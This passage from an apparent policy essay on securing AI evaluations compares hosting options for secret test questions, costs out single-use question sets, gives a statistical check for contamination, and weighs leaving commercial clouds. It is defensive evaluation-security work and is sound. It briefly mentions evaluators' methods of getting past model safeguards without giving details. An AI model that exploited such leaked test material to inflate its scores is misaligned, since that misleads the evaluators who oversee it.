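| Classified site, with the weights inside | Everything, if the government runs the machines | Everything except the results it gets | Cleared staff, slow work and findings that are hard to share | Its weights |
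| Isolated commercial cloud, with the weights inside | Little, if the host decides to look | Everything, unless the host passes it on | Cleared staff and a special contract | Its weights |
| A different ordinary cloud for each developer | Little, if the tests share questions | Answers and findings, unless a host passes them on | Several platforms to secure | Nothing |
| Only the prompts leave the evaluator's machines | Everything except what its machines process for the models | Answers, unused questions and findings | A few machines and people to run them | Nothing |

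### Questions that an evaluator uses once

Reusing prompts that have left these machines is still a problem, because the developer may have kept them and trained on them. The evaluator can avoid this by using each question only once. Training on old questions then gives the developer no advantage on the next test, unless the new questions are very similar.

Using questions once can mean using them for one sitting, as in a school exam. If three developers deliver models in the same fortnight, the evaluator can test all three with the same 300 questions, because none of the companies has time to make much use of them. But developers release models on their own schedules, so an evaluator may have to write several sets of questions a year.

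The main cost is experts' time. Suppose each question takes six hours, including writing it, having a second expert solve it, and reviewing the result. Suppose also that experts cost £100 an hour and the evaluator holds four sittings a year with 300 questions each. These round figures are illustrative, and hard questions could take far longer.

| Plan | Questions written in year 1 | Expert hours | Cost | Cost in each later year |
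|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 300 every time, plus a reserve of 100 | 400 | 2,400 | £240,000 | Nothing, until something leaks |
| 200 fixed questions, plus 100 new ones per sitting | 600 | 3,600 | £360,000 | £240,000 |
| 300 new questions per sitting | 1,200 | 7,200 | £720,000 | £720,000 |

At 1,600 working hours a year, the last plan would keep four or five experts busy full time. Hacking challenges would take more work. If each takes one person a week to build, 40 would take that person a full working year, and the evaluator would need 40 more for the next round of testing.

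The middle plan is probably the best value for most evaluators. Its 200 fixed questions let evaluators compare models, and its 100 new ones show roughly how far to trust that comparison. If a model gets 70% of the fixed questions right and 60% of the new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 5.9 points, so the gap would have to reach about 11.5 points to be statistically significant. This check would therefore catch heavy training on the fixed questions but miss a small leak.

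A gap could also mean that the new questions are harder. The evaluator can check this in advance by trying both sets of questions on its own open-weight models. It should use models that were available before the first test run, because a newer one might have been trained on the fixed questions.

With a reserve, the evaluator can check a suspicious score the same day by asking the 100 unused questions. At the prices above, the reserve costs £60,000 to write, and it may sit unused for years while models improve and questions about current software go out of date. A large reserve is therefore wasteful, and the evaluator should replace older questions before they become too easy.

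The evaluator can publish harmless questions once they are retired and let outsiders check them for mistakes, which gives a secret test some of the scrutiny that public tests get. The evaluator can't do this with questions about making weapons.

Constantly writing new questions creates a security risk, because it requires more writers and reviewers, each of whom has a copy for a while. The Mercor breach showed how much can leak through the companies that supply such people. Using each question only once also does not protect the findings, or a method of getting past a model's safeguards that the evaluator hopes to use again.

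### The case against moving

Security is the strongest reason to stay on a big cloud. Amazon can afford specialists to monitor its systems around the clock, while an evaluator might have a handful of engineers who also have other duties. AISI found serious faults in its own research platform in 2026, even though AWS owned the underlying machines. On its own hardware, AISI would also have to manage firmware, locks, spare parts and backups. A foreign intelligence service could find a server left unpatched for six months easier to break into than AWS, and it has a clearer motive to steal the tests than Amazon does.

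Chips are also scarce. An evaluator that gave up commercial clouds entirely would have to buy GPUs or compete for time on machines like Isambard-AI. Renting suits an evaluator much better than owning, because it needs very few GPUs in a normal week and a great many when a large open-weight model comes out.

Carrying files between two networks also causes delays. Staff change a test many times while preparing it. If each change takes an extra hour, 50 changes add 50 hours, which is more than a working week, and AISI's automated tests were meant to take only one or two weeks. People under that pressure find shortcuts. If a tired researcher pastes 300 questions into an online document, the questions are less secure than they would have been in a well-run cloud account.

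The benefit is also limited, because the developer still gets the prompts and the host has good commercial reasons not to look at the rest. An evaluator worried only that models will be trained on its questions should spend its money on new questions first.

These are good arguments against moving a whole platform, but they are much weaker against moving only the answer key, the unused questions, the grading and the draft findings, which need little computing power and which staff don't change fifty times a week. An evaluator could prepare its tests in the cloud with mock questions and add the real ones at the end. That would avoid most of the delay and leave only a small system to guard. The evaluator could also keep encrypted backups on AWS if it held the only keys.
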